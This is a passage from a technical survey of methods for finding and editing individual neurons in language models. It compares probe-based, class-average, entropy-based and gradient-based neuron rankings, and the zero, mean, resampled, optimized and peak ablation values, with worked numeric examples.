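Here $A_{\text{top}}$ and $A_{\text{bottom}}$ are the accuracies with only the top or bottom 20% of neurons, $A_\lambda$ is the accuracy with all neurons, and $A_0$ is the accuracy with all neurons but without the two penalties. The formula favors a ranking that separates useful neurons from the rest without losing much accuracy. A classifier retrained on 400 of the 9,984 neurons across all of BERT's layers predicted parts of speech with 95.86% accuracy, compared with 96.04% for all of them.

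The ranking was less informative for the harder task of labeling each word's grammatical role in detail. Keeping the top 20% of BERT's neurons gave 75.13% accuracy, compared with 71.11% for a random 20%.

A neuron's weight depends on its scale and its correlation with other neurons as well as its importance. A neuron that varies between −0.1 and 0.1 needs ten times the weight of one that varies between −1 and 1 to have the same influence, but rescaling all neurons to the same spread before training solves this. Correlation is a harder problem. Suppose two neurons always have the same value and the classifier needs a total weight of 4 on them. Weights of 4 and 0 give the same predictions as weights of 2 and 2, but the sum of squares is 16 for the uneven split and 8 for the even one. The $\lambda_2$ term therefore favors the even split, and both neurons then rank below an unrelated neuron with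 a weight of 3.

### Adding one neuron at a time

In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) criticize weight-based rankings for this sensitivity and rank neurons by how well they predict the label. Their method first picks the single neuron that predicts best, then the neuron that most improves the prediction when added to the first, and so on. With an ordinary classifier, choosing 50 neurons from one layer of BERT this way would require training more than 37,000 classifiers, with 768 in the first round, 767 in the second, and one fewer in each round after that.

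A Gaussian classifier avoids the retraining. For each value $v$ of a property, such as past tense, the researchers fit a multivariate bell curve with mean $\mu_v$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$ to the activation vectors of words with that value. To get a classifier for a smaller group of neurons $C$, they keep only the entries of $\mu_v$ and $\Sigma_v$ that belong to $C$:

$$p(v \mid h_C) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h_C;\, \mu_{v,C}, \Sigma_{v,C})}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(h_C;\, \mu_{v',C}, \Sigma_{v',C})}.$$

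In each round, they add the neuron $n$ that gives the highest total log-probability to the correct values of words outside the training data:

$$\arg\max_{n}\; \sum_i \log p\!\left(v_i \mid h_{i,\,C \cup \{n\}}\right).$$

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied this to 36 languages. On average, about 35 of 768 neurons held a reasonable amount of the available information, and further neurons added little. Two neurons in multilingual BERT were enough to largely separate the English past and present tenses.

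*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) notes that the method assumes that activations follow a Gaussian distribution and that neurons can safely be chosen one at a time. A neuron that stays near zero on most words and jumps on a few violates the first assumption, so the method may miss it. The second assumption fails when the best pair of neurons does not include the best single neuron. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) describes another way to avoid retraining, using a single probe whose weights work for any group of neurons.

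### Differences between class averages

The simplest ranking needs no classifier. For every value $z$ of a property, the researcher averages the activations of all words with that value to get $q(z)$. The score of neuron $i$ adds up the differences between these averages:

$$r_i = \sum_{z,\,z'} \left| q_i(z) - q_i(z') \right|.$$

Omer Antverg and Yonatan Belinkov introduced this ranking as Probeless in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. It needs labelled words, but once the activations are recorded, they only need to be averaged and sorted.

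The Probeless formula doesn't account for how much a neuron's activation varies within each class. A neuron whose class averages differ by 1 but whose activation typically varies by 5 within each class predicts the class poorly. Probeless still ranks it above a neuron whose averages differ by 0.5 and whose activation varies by only 0.1, even though the second neuron predicts the class much better.

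In practice, the method used to select neurons may matter less than expected. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) compared several ways of choosing one to eight neurons for a probe in decoder-only models. The best methods were always within 1% of each other, and the simple difference in means performed comparably to much more complex methods.

### When a good probe hides a bad ranking

Researchers usually tested a ranking by training a probe on its top neurons, using the same kind of probe that had produced the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov argue that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe, because a strong probe can get good results from badly chosen neurons. They separated the two by testing each ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian probe.

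Their main experiments used two multilingual encoder-only models, M-BERT and XLM-R, and words in Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. For each model, they tested 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, covering 13 grammatical attributes and layers 2, 7 and 12. They used the linear, Gaussian and Probeless rankings in normal and reverse order, plus a random order for comparison.

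In almost half of the M-BERT combinations, the top neurons gave the best accuracy, followed by random neurons and then the bottom neurons, as expected, regardless of the classifier. In the other combinations, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier with random or even bottom-ranked neurons beat the linear classifier with its own top neurons, and sometimes the linear classifier beat the Gaussian one in the same way. Someone who tested each ranking only with its own classifier would have attributed the difference to the neurons rather than the classifier.

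To find out why the Gaussian classifier did so well, Antverg and Belinkov used a control task that gives each word an arbitrary label. A classifier can succeed at this task only by memorizing words, and the Gaussian classifier memorized more than the linear one. Memorization is especially useful for parts of speech, since a word like "the" has the same label almost everywhere. The Gaussian classifier had the advantage in most part-of-speech combinations. The linear classifier had the advantage where few or none of the informative neurons followed a Gaussian distribution. In those cases, the Gaussian classifier was sometimes less accurate than always guessing the most common label.

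Using the same classifier with each ranking makes it possible to compare the rankings. For small groups of neurons, even the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. Its own ranking was better for larger groups, where the Gaussian method's greedy search has skipped more of the possible combinations. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than both.

### Which ranking changes the output

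The order was different when Antverg and Belinkov edited the models, which they did only in English, Spanish and French because their software for analysing the predicted words did not support the other languages. At every word with the property, they shifted the top-ranked neurons from the average for the current value towards the average for another value. The shift was up to eight times the difference between the averages, with the largest multiple for the highest-ranked neuron. An edit again counted as successful if the model predicted the same word in a different grammatical form, such as "made" instead of "makes".

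The table gives M-BERT's success rates for edits in layer 2 at the point where adding more neurons stopped helping much. The number of neurons is in parentheses.

| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 4% (70) | 2% (60) | 6% (90) |
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
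| French number | 19% (110) | 9% (150) | 25% (60) |

Across eight properties and three layers, Probeless had the highest success rate in 19 of 24 cases and the linear ranking had the highest in the other five. The Gaussian ranking, which had produced the best small groups for probing, never came first. The results were closer in XLM-R, where Probeless came first in 11 cases, the linear ranking came first in eight, and five were ties.

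The Probeless edits also caused more errors of other kinds. In the Spanish gender edit from the table, M-BERT predicted the wrong word 49% of the time, and 12 percentage points of that were errors other than the intended change. Zeroing the same 50 neurons caused errors in only 1% of cases and never changed the gender, so an ablation would have made the neurons look irrelevant.

One reason for the reversal is that a probe can use information that the model doesn't use, as with neuron B in the invented model of the first section. Redundancy is probably another. If five neurons all indicate that a noun is plural, a greedy probe gains little from the other four once it has the first. But if the model adds up all five, editing only one may not be enough to change the word. Probeless ranks all five highly because it scores each neuron separately.

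However, the design of the edit may have favored Probeless. The size of each shift depends on the difference between the neuron's class averages, and Probeless picks the neurons with the largest difference. With the same number of neurons and the same multiples, it therefore changed the activations the most. The study doesn't compare the three rankings using equally large changes, so it is uncertain how much of Probeless's advantage comes from choosing neurons that the model uses.

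### Neurons that respond to one category

Some behaviours depend on the kind of text rather than on individual words. To find neurons that are specific to one language, Tang and colleagues ran decoder-only models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and recorded how often each neuron's activation was above zero. If $p_k$ is this share for language $k$, they divide it by the sum over all languages to get $p'_k$ and compute

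$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k.$$

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. Entropy is high when a neuron is active equally often in all languages and low when its activity is concentrated in a few. With seven languages and natural logarithms, the maximum is 1.95. A neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens and 2% of the tokens in each other language scores about 0.75.

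A neuron that is active on 0.6% of French tokens and 0.02% of the others has the same score, although it is hardly ever active. Tang and colleagues therefore keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores and remove those that don't exceed a minimum activation rate in at least one language. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, this minimum was 0.515. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which uses LAPE to look for neurons specific to programming languages, describes the method as highly dependent on such thresholds.

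When Tang and colleagues zeroed the neurons for one language, the model got worse at predicting text in that language, while its predictions in most other languages changed little. Zeroing affected the model's written answers more broadly. When they zeroed the French neurons, the average rating GPT-4 gave the answers, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 4.19 to 2.50 in French and from 3.51 to 2.29 in Spanish. Neurons that look specific to French can therefore be almost as important for a related language.

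LAPE also ignores everything about an activation except whether it is positive. If a neuron is usually at −0.2 in English and near zero in other languages, it can distinguish English well, but LAPE counts it as inactive in English. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full distributions of a neuron's activations instead. For two languages with densities $p_k(v)$ and $p_{k'}(v)$, the overlap is

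$$S_{k,k'} = \int \min\!\left(p_k(v),\, p_{k'}(v)\right) dv,$$

which is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. The method splits the languages into the two groups that are easiest to tell apart, and keeps the neuron if even the most similar pair across the groups has a small overlap.

In Llama-3.1-8B, overwriting the neurons chosen this way with their average in other languages did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language on Wikipedia text as overwriting LAPE's neurons. To check whether the size of the change explained the damage, the researchers shifted random neurons by the same number of standard deviations, which had only about 1% of the effect. Changing the negative neurons for English switched the output to the intended other language 75% of the time, compared with 1% for LAPE's English neurons. LAPE's neurons were better for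 switching into English, succeeding 97% of the time compared with 71%. The evidence covers seven languages, and only models with gated feed-forward layers, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers.

Both methods look for selective neurons, but a selective neuron isn't necessarily important. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos et al., 2018) found that how strongly a unit in an image classifier favored one class was a poor guide to how much ablating it reduced accuracy. Zhou and colleagues replied the same year that single units do contribute to recognizing particular classes, and that a small change in overall accuracy can hide this. Researchers should therefore measure a candidate neuron's effect on the behavior of interest as well as on overall performance.

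### Estimating effects with gradients

The methods so far compare a neuron's activations on different inputs, and ignore what the rest of the model does with them. A gradient supplies this information. The gradient of the margin $m$ with respect to an activation $a$ is the change in $m$ per unit of change in $a$, for very small changes. If a researcher plans to replace $a$ with $a'$, the estimated effect is

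$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

With $a' = 0$, the size of the estimate is activation times gradient. One ordinary forward pass and one backward pass, as in training, give the gradients for all neurons at all positions. In a translation model, the backward pass continues from the decoder through attention into the encoder, so it covers encoder neurons too.

Gradients can reverse a ranking of neurons based on differences in average activation. Suppose neuron A's average activation differs by 2.0 between singular and plural nouns, while neuron B's differs by only 0.5. A ranks higher on this measure, but its gradient is only 0.1, while B's is 3.

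| Neuron | Difference between classes | Gradient | Estimated effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

Probeless would rank neuron A first, and if both neurons vary equally within each class, A is also the better predictor of number. But the later layers respond much more strongly to neuron B, so B is the better candidate for changing the verb.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same over the whole change, which is often false. For example, B might affect the margin only through a later neuron that is barely active and switches off once B has changed by 0.05. The actual effect is then 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, which is a tenth of the estimate and less than A's 0.2. The estimate can also be too low. If the margin is $2\min(a, 1)$ and $a$ is 3, the gradient is 0 because a small change to $a$ doesn't affect the margin, but setting $a$ to zero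 lowers the margin by 2.

Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values. Arora and colleagues compute the score of a neuron with activation $a$ on the original input and $a'$ on a contrasting input as

$$\mathrm{IG} = (a - a')\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\,a' + \frac{i}{n}(a - a')}.$$

In the example with $a = 3$ and $a' = 0$, ten steps put the neuron at 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and so on up to 3. The gradient is 2 at the first three points and 0 at the rest, so the score is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, close to the true effect of 2. This takes ten backward passes instead of one. Scoring many neurons in the same ten passes requires moving them together, so each neuron's score depends partly on the values of the others.

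RelP needs only one backward pass because it simplifies the model for that pass. The forward run is unchanged, but the backward pass treats some numbers from it as constants: the attention weights, the divisor in layer normalization, and part of the activation function. The score is the usual product with the gradient of this simplified model:

$$\mathrm{RelP} = (a - a')\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{simplified}}}{\partial a}.$$

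RelP can help with the activation function in Llama models, which multiplies its input $x$ by $\sigma(x)$, a number between 0 and 1 that itself depends on $x$. At $x = -1.28$ the function reaches its lowest point, about −0.28, so the ordinary gradient is zero, which suggests that the input has no effect. RelP holds $\sigma(x)$ at its current value of 0.22, so the gradient is 0.22, and multiplying it by −1.28 gives the correct contribution of −0.28.

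RelP also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed numbers. If the numbers are 2 and 3, activation times gradient gives each a score of 6, for a total of 12, which is twice their product. With the gradient halved, each gets a score of 3, and the scores add up to the product, 6.

Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients on their verb-agreement task, ranking neurons on 300 pairs of inputs and testing the rankings on 40 new pairs. RelP did better in almost all their tests, and the model kept almost all of its preference for the right verb when they ablated all but RelP's top 200 or so neurons. Because RelP's simplification holds the attention weights constant, its scores leave out a neuron's effect on which words the later layers attend to. This weakness could matter in translation, which depends heavily on attention to the source.

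### Measuring the effect of a shortlist

The direct alternative is to overwrite each neuron in turn and record how the margin changes. This needs no assumption about gradients, but it takes one run per neuron for every input. For 300 sentences and the 352,000 neurons of the smallest LLaMA-2 model, that is more than 105 million runs, even if each run overwrites the neuron at all positions at once. RelP would need 300 runs, each with a backward pass.

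Combining the two is usually the best compromise. If the researcher uses RelP to choose 200 candidates and then measures each on the 300 sentences, the measurements take 60,000 runs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* proposes the same approach for probes, using fast methods to find the relevant neurons and slower ones to verify them.

The measurements are necessary because even a good attribution method selects some neurons that don't have the expected effect. Arora and colleagues used RelP to study how a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for conversation names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores, chose 23 whose descriptions were especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups. Rescaling the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer as their descriptions suggested. Rescaling the sixth, whose neurons respond to the word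 "state" and related ideas, did not change it.

A shortlist can also leave out neurons that matter. In the comparison of language neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the 989 neurons selected by both LAPE and the distribution method had the most specific effects, but removing the 1,983 found only by the distribution method did slightly more damage to their target languages. It is therefore worth taking candidates from more than one ranking. Measuring a random sample of neurons outside the shortlist gives an idea of how much it missed. Even measuring every neuron individually can miss a pair in which either neuron is enough on its own, because removing one leaves the other in place.

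### Matching the method to the data

With labelled data, the difference between class averages is a good starting point, since it is fast and worked well in Antverg and Belinkov's edits. Multiplying each difference by the average gradient of the margin then lowers the ranking of neurons that the model doesn't use. A linear probe is more useful for finding where the model stores a property, provided the researcher checks it against a control task. If the labels apply to whole texts, as language labels do, LAPE or the comparison of full distributions is more suitable.

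Paired inputs that differ only in the property of interest are better for finding neurons that affect the output. "The parents" and "The parent" differ almost only in number, so most neurons unrelated to number have similar activations on both and get low scores. RelP needs the least compute of the well-tested methods for decoder-only models. Integrated gradients are a reasonable alternative for encoder-decoder models, where RelP would also need rules for the decoder's attention to the encoder.

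A single failing output has no class averages to compare. The researcher can instead use RelP or integrated gradients with $a' = 0$ to attribute the margin between the wrong word and the right one to neurons, at the step where the mistake occurs. A zero baseline tends to give high scores to neurons that are active on almost every input, including some that have little to do with the mistake. If a small change to the source sentence makes the model translate it correctly, comparing the two versions will usually give a shorter and more relevant list.

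## Choosing the value to write and the place to write it

After shortlisting neurons, a researcher has to choose what value to write into each one, and at which layer and tokens. These choices can affect the conclusion as much as the choice of neurons. For example, the same group of neurons can look essential when the researcher sets it to zero but irrelevant when the researcher uses values from other inputs.

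### What each value tests

| Value written | Question it answers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Does the output need the neuron's contribution at all? | Later layers treat zero as "nothing here" |
| Mean | Does the output depend on how this input differs from the average? | The average is itself a normal value |
| Resampled | Does the output depend on anything specific to this input? | The other inputs differ in the relevant respect |
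| Patched | Does the neuron carry the difference between two chosen inputs? | The inputs differ only in the property of interest |
| Scaled (activation times a factor) | Does a stronger or weaker signal change the output? | The neuron is already active on this input |
| Clamped | Can the neuron push the output a chosen way? | Later layers respond sensibly to the chosen value |

Suppose a neuron adds 0.4 times its activation to the margin. Its activation is 2.6 on the question under study, 2.4 on another question and 2.5 on average. Zeroing the activation lowers the margin by 1.04, replacing it with the mean lowers the margin by 0.04, and resampling it from the other question lowers the margin by 0.08. All three results are correct. The output depends on the neuron's contribution, but hardly on the part of it that is specific to this question.

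Mean and resampled values also depend on which inputs supply them. If every input is a question about a capital city, the average still contains the information that the question is about one. Patching has a similar limit. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that the contrasting input usually shares most of its words with the original, so the patched value can still contain useful information about the original.

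A neuron's mean activation may be a value that the neuron rarely or never takes. If a neuron is always near −1 for singular nouns and near +1 for plural ones, and both are equally common, its mean is about 0, but the later layers may never have received a 0 from it.

Scaling a neuron by 0 is the same as zeroing it, and scaling by a negative factor reverses its contribution. Clamping can strengthen a property that the input already has or introduce one that it lacks. Scaling can strengthen a property but can't introduce one, because a neuron at 0 stays at 0 whatever the factor.

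### A group that mattered without carrying the answer

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found a group of neurons for which zeroing and resampling gave opposite results. The decoder-only model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz ranked neurons in two layers by the effect of zeroing them, chose 12, and overwrote them at the last token of the prompt.

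| Edit | Change in the answer margin |
|---|---|
| Zero in the 12 chosen neurons | −27% |
| Zero in 12 random neurons | 0% |
| Values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from a question with the other correct letter | +1% |
| Mean over the other capital questions | 0% |

The same neuron had the largest effect on all ten original questions, even after Yavuz swapped the two options, which would be odd for a neuron that carries a particular answer. Zeroing alone would otherwise have made a convincing case, since zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions, and their effects carried over to rephrased questions.

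The activations explain the conflict. Their median size was 2.53, but they typically differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12, so writing the average changes a typical neuron's activation about a twentieth as much as zeroing does. Together the neurons act much like the constant $b$ in the feed-forward formula, and zeroing them removes a constant that the answer depends on. There was no sign that they carry information about Paris or Stockholm.

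The constant may still mark a feature that all the prompts share, such as the two-option format, which exchanging values between those prompts would not reveal. Yavuz also chose the neurons by ranking them on the effect of zeroing, which made this outcome more likely because it favors neurons with large activations on every input.

This is a small, single-author preprint, with one 0.6-billion-parameter model, 20 questions and one random control group per question. It shows that zeroing can mislead in this way, but not how often. In its experiment on two-step questions, values from other questions did about as much damage as zeros.

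### Values that do the least damage

A replacement value can harm the output in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the model was using, and only this harm measures what the component contributed. In spoofing, the new value gives the model false information. The model may then treat the input as a different one, or the new value may contradict the other activations and produce a state that never occurred in training.

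To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson look for the constant that does the least damage. If $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on input $x$, $M(x; a)$ is its output with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two, optimal ablation writes

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big).$$

Gradient descent adjusts the value, starting from the mean, while the model's weights stay fixed. No other method that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. Resampling from independently drawn inputs, for instance, writes many different constants, and their average damage can't be lower than that of the best one. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resampled values must therefore come from spoofing.

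They tested this on GPT-2 small, a decoder-only model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as substituting the mean. It did 89% as much damage as patching from a sentence with different names, and its ranking of components was the closest to patching's. The components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, so the percentages may be quite different for single neurons.

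The value also affects how small a part of the model seems sufficient for a task. When Li and Janson kept 1,000 connections between components and ablated the rest, the remaining error was 62% lower with optimal constants than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values. They acknowledge that the optimized constants may bring in mechanisms the model does not normally use for the task. A neuron that normally carries exact information about the input may also have no neutral value.

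Writing the neuron's most common value takes less compute. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) suggests that a neuron has a default activation and departs from it when the input contains something relevant. Its method, peak ablation, sorts the neuron's activations into narrow bins and writes the midpoint of the fullest one. For the number neuron with values near −1 and +1, this avoids the unnatural 0, but it makes all nouns look singular or all nouns look plural.

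When a random half of the neurons inside its attention layers were ablated, the decoder-only model Mistral 7B's next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. Resampling reduced it to between 18% and 27%, but the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, which is a much harsher test than using another sentence from the same task.

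The first three methods are close because most of these neurons are centered on zero. Peak ablation also isn't always the best method. In RoBERTa, an encoder-only model, accuracy after 90% ablation was 11.2% with zeros and 6.4% with peak values. The choice could matter more for feed-forward neurons, whose activations are often lopsided, but Pochinkov and colleagues did not test them.

### When zero is an ordinary value

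Setting a neuron to zero does not always switch it off, and neurons that respond to one language are an example. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares zeroing a language's neurons with replacing their activations with their average in the other languages. Because the averages come from other languages, this replacement is closer to patching than to ordinary mean ablation. The table shows how much each edit increases the average negative log-probability of the correct token in the language whose neurons are edited, for Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia text.

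| Language | Neurons | Increase with zero | Increase with the other languages' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 188 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Spanish | 616 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| French | 780 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Japanese | 247 | 0.834 | 1.596 |
| Vietnamese | 199 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 915 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
| Chinese | 27 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

An increase in loss of 1.466 makes the correct English token about 4.3 times less likely on average, while an increase of 0.011 makes it only about 1% less likely. The 188 English neurons have an average activation of 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on text in other languages. On English text, 70% of them are negative on average. Zero is therefore an ordinary value for English, so a researcher who only tried setting these neurons to zero would conclude that they hardly matter.

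The same explanation doesn't work for Spanish. The Spanish neurons average 1.17 on Spanish text and −0.01 on other languages, so the two edits should be almost identical, yet one does 11 times as much damage as the other. A few neurons with unusual averages in other languages could explain this difference, since an average over 616 neurons would hide them. The study describes the two edits as having "relatively similar" effects outside English, but its figures for Spanish and French contradict this.

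The effect of the value also depends on how the researcher found the neurons. LAPE selects neurons that are mostly inactive outside one language, so zero is close to their value in other languages. For LAPE's Spanish neurons, the increase was 0.066 when the value written was zero and 0.075 when it was the other languages' average.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, used LAPE to control which language decoder-only models write in. In their main test, the model received one of six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in one of 21 languages and had to answer in another. They zeroed the neurons for the question's language and added to each neuron of the target language its average activation $b_i$ in that language:

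$$a_i \leftarrow a_i + b_i.$$

Adding a value to a neuron's activation keeps the differences between tokens, which replacement erases. With the largest set of neurons, Llama-3.1-8B answered in the target language 55.4% of the time when $b_i$ was added to the activation and 42.8% when $b_i$ replaced it. These figures come from a language classifier, so they do not measure whether the answers were fluent or correct. Adding also changes an already positive activation more than replacing does, and the comparison did not control for the size of the change.

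In another test, Gurgurov and colleagues switched off the neurons for English, and then for other common languages, to find out which language the model would use instead. Setting the neurons to zero was not enough in either model. They used −1 in Llama-3.1-8B and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo, where values from 0 to −2 had failed. With English switched off, Llama answered a few of the 70 English questions in Spanish, French or Russian.

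These negative values are probably impossible in normal operation. Gurgurov and colleagues describe the activations they edit as the output of the gate's activation function, which in Llama never goes below about −0.28. If so, no text could produce −1, and writing it reverses the neuron's contribution instead of removing it, and makes that contribution larger than any natural negative value would. They also chose the values for their effect, so the test is weak evidence that the model needs these neurons to write English, though it does show that they can push the model out of English.

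### Values the model never produces

A model learns its weights from the activations that occur in training, so it isn't guaranteed to behave sensibly when a neuron is set outside its usual range. Keeping each neuron within that range is a useful precaution, and would have ruled out the −50 that Bau and colleagues wrote into an LSTM state. But it isn't sufficient, because values that are normal individually can be abnormal in combination.

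Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. If we take the first neuron's value from the state (1, 0) and write it into the state (0, 1), we get (1, 1). Each value is within its neuron's natural range, but the new state is about 1.41 from the center, which is outside the circle. They prove that for almost any shape of the natural region, patching between some pairs of natural states produces a state outside the region. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the neuron axes, because it contains every combination of the neurons' natural values.

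Leaving the natural region is sometimes harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, and the unnatural part $v$ of the change satisfies $Wv = 0$, the layer's output is the same with or without it. In other cases the change activates a part of the network that ordinary inputs never use. In an example by Grant and colleagues, four neurons $h_1$ to $h_4$ feed three later ones:

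$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),$$

$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network assigns class A if $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$ is positive. To change the class from B to A, the researcher adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ | $u_1, u_2, u_3$ | Sum |
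|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, example 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, example 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, example 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, example 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B example 1 after the edit | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B example 2 after the edit | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the natural A states | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

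The edit succeeds on both B states, but on example 1 it does so through $u_3$, which is zero for every natural state. A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly think the edit had reproduced how the network recognizes A. The last row shows a risk of using mean values, because the average of two A states is not an A state for this network.

Such an edit can also cause errors that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a class C, whose score is $u_3 + v - 1$, where $v$ is a number from the context. Class B has a fixed score of 0.25, and $u_3$ now contributes only half its value to the score for A. For an unedited B input, C wins only if $v$ is above 1.25. After the edit of B example 1, C wins whenever $v$ is above 0.75. A test set in which $v$ stays low would not reveal the problem.

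The example proves that this can happen, but it uses a network built for the purpose, so it doesn't show how often this happens in trained models. Li and Janson had argued that a model is unlikely to contain many dormant mechanisms that can perform a complex task, because such redundancy would waste capacity. That argument is weaker for simple outputs, such as a choice between two verb forms, which a stray activation could change. In trained models, Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods, all of which edit directions or learned features. All three moved activations away from the natural distribution, but the researchers stress that this shift doesn't by itself make a method's conclusions wrong.

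They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in varied contexts. For neuron edits, a practical way to measure the shift is to record the usual range of every neuron on ordinary text, then count how many later neurons leave their range after the edit. Trying several values also shows whether an effect appears only beyond the natural range.

### Which layer and which tokens

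The effect of an edit depends on how much of the network comes after it. A change in an early layer can spread to other tokens through attention, and many later layers can respond to it. In a decoder, a change in the last feed-forward layer affects only the prediction at its own position, because no attention layer follows.

The best layer varies between models. Gurgurov and colleagues found that the language-specific neurons of Llama-3.1-8B are concentrated in layers 17 to 28, whereas studies of some older models found them in both early and late layers. A layer that works in one model is therefore only a starting point when searching for the best layer in another.

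The replacement value can even affect which layer appears to matter. Li and Janson gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and hid the subject by overwriting its token embeddings. They then restored the original outputs of five neighboring attention layers at the last token and measured how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returned. When they hid the subject with random noise, the best group of layers recovered 20.2%, and the middle groups, centered on layers 15 to 23, recovered 7.0% on average. When they used optimized constants instead, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% and the middle groups only 1.7%, which made it much clearer which layers mattered.

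In a gated feed-forward layer, there are also two places to write the value: the gate's output $a$, or the neuron's activation $z = a \cdot u$, where $u$ comes from a second set of weights. Setting either to zero has the same result, but setting $a$ to its mean lets the neuron's contribution vary with $u$, while setting $z$ to its mean fixes it. The study of language neurons compared the two in Llama-3.1-8B by dividing the damage to the target languages by the damage to the others. With the same method of selecting neurons, the ratio was 194 for edits to $a$ and 97 for edits to $z$. The averages for different languages are about four times closer together at $z$, so the edit is smaller there.

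A researcher can edit neurons at one token position, a few or all of them. Yavuz edited only the last token of the prompt, so the lack of question-specific content was shown only for the 12 neurons at that position. Information about Paris could still have reached the answer from earlier tokens. Editing every position is more likely to catch all the relevant information, but it also changes the activations for words unrelated to the behaviour.

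In a decoder-only model, the causal mask prevents an edit from affecting earlier tokens. Editing neurons at the prompt tokens is suitable for properties of the input, such as whether a noun is plural. For properties of the whole output, such as its language, editing neurons at the generated tokens as well makes more sense.

### Encoder edits and decoder edits

In an encoder-decoder, the encoder runs once per sentence, and the decoder uses the encoder's states at every output step. An encoder edit is therefore needed only once per sentence. In the pseudocode below, which leaves out layer normalization, `a[p, i]` is the activation of neuron `i` at position `p`.

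```
# Encoder edit: once per source sentence
x = embed(source)
for n in encoder_layers:
    x = x + self_attention(n, x)
    a = neurons(n, x)
    if n == chosen_layer:
        for p in chosen_source_positions:
            for i in chosen_neurons:
                a[p, i] = new_value[i]
    x = x + output_projection(n, a)
states = x

output = [start]
while output[-1] != end and len(output) < max_length:
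    scores = run_decoder(states, output)    # no edit here
    output.append(best_token(scores))
```

Attention determines how strongly an edit to a source word's encoder state affects each output word. If the edit adds $\delta$ to the finished state and the attention weights stay the same, the weighted sum that the decoder reads changes by $\delta$ times the weight on that source word. An output word with a weight of 0.8 on the edited word receives 80% of $\delta$, while one with a weight of 0.05 receives 5%. An edit to a source verb therefore acts mainly on the verb's translation, and the researcher does not need to know when the decoder will produce it. In practice, the edit can also change the attention weights, and an edit below the top encoder layer spreads to the states of other source words.

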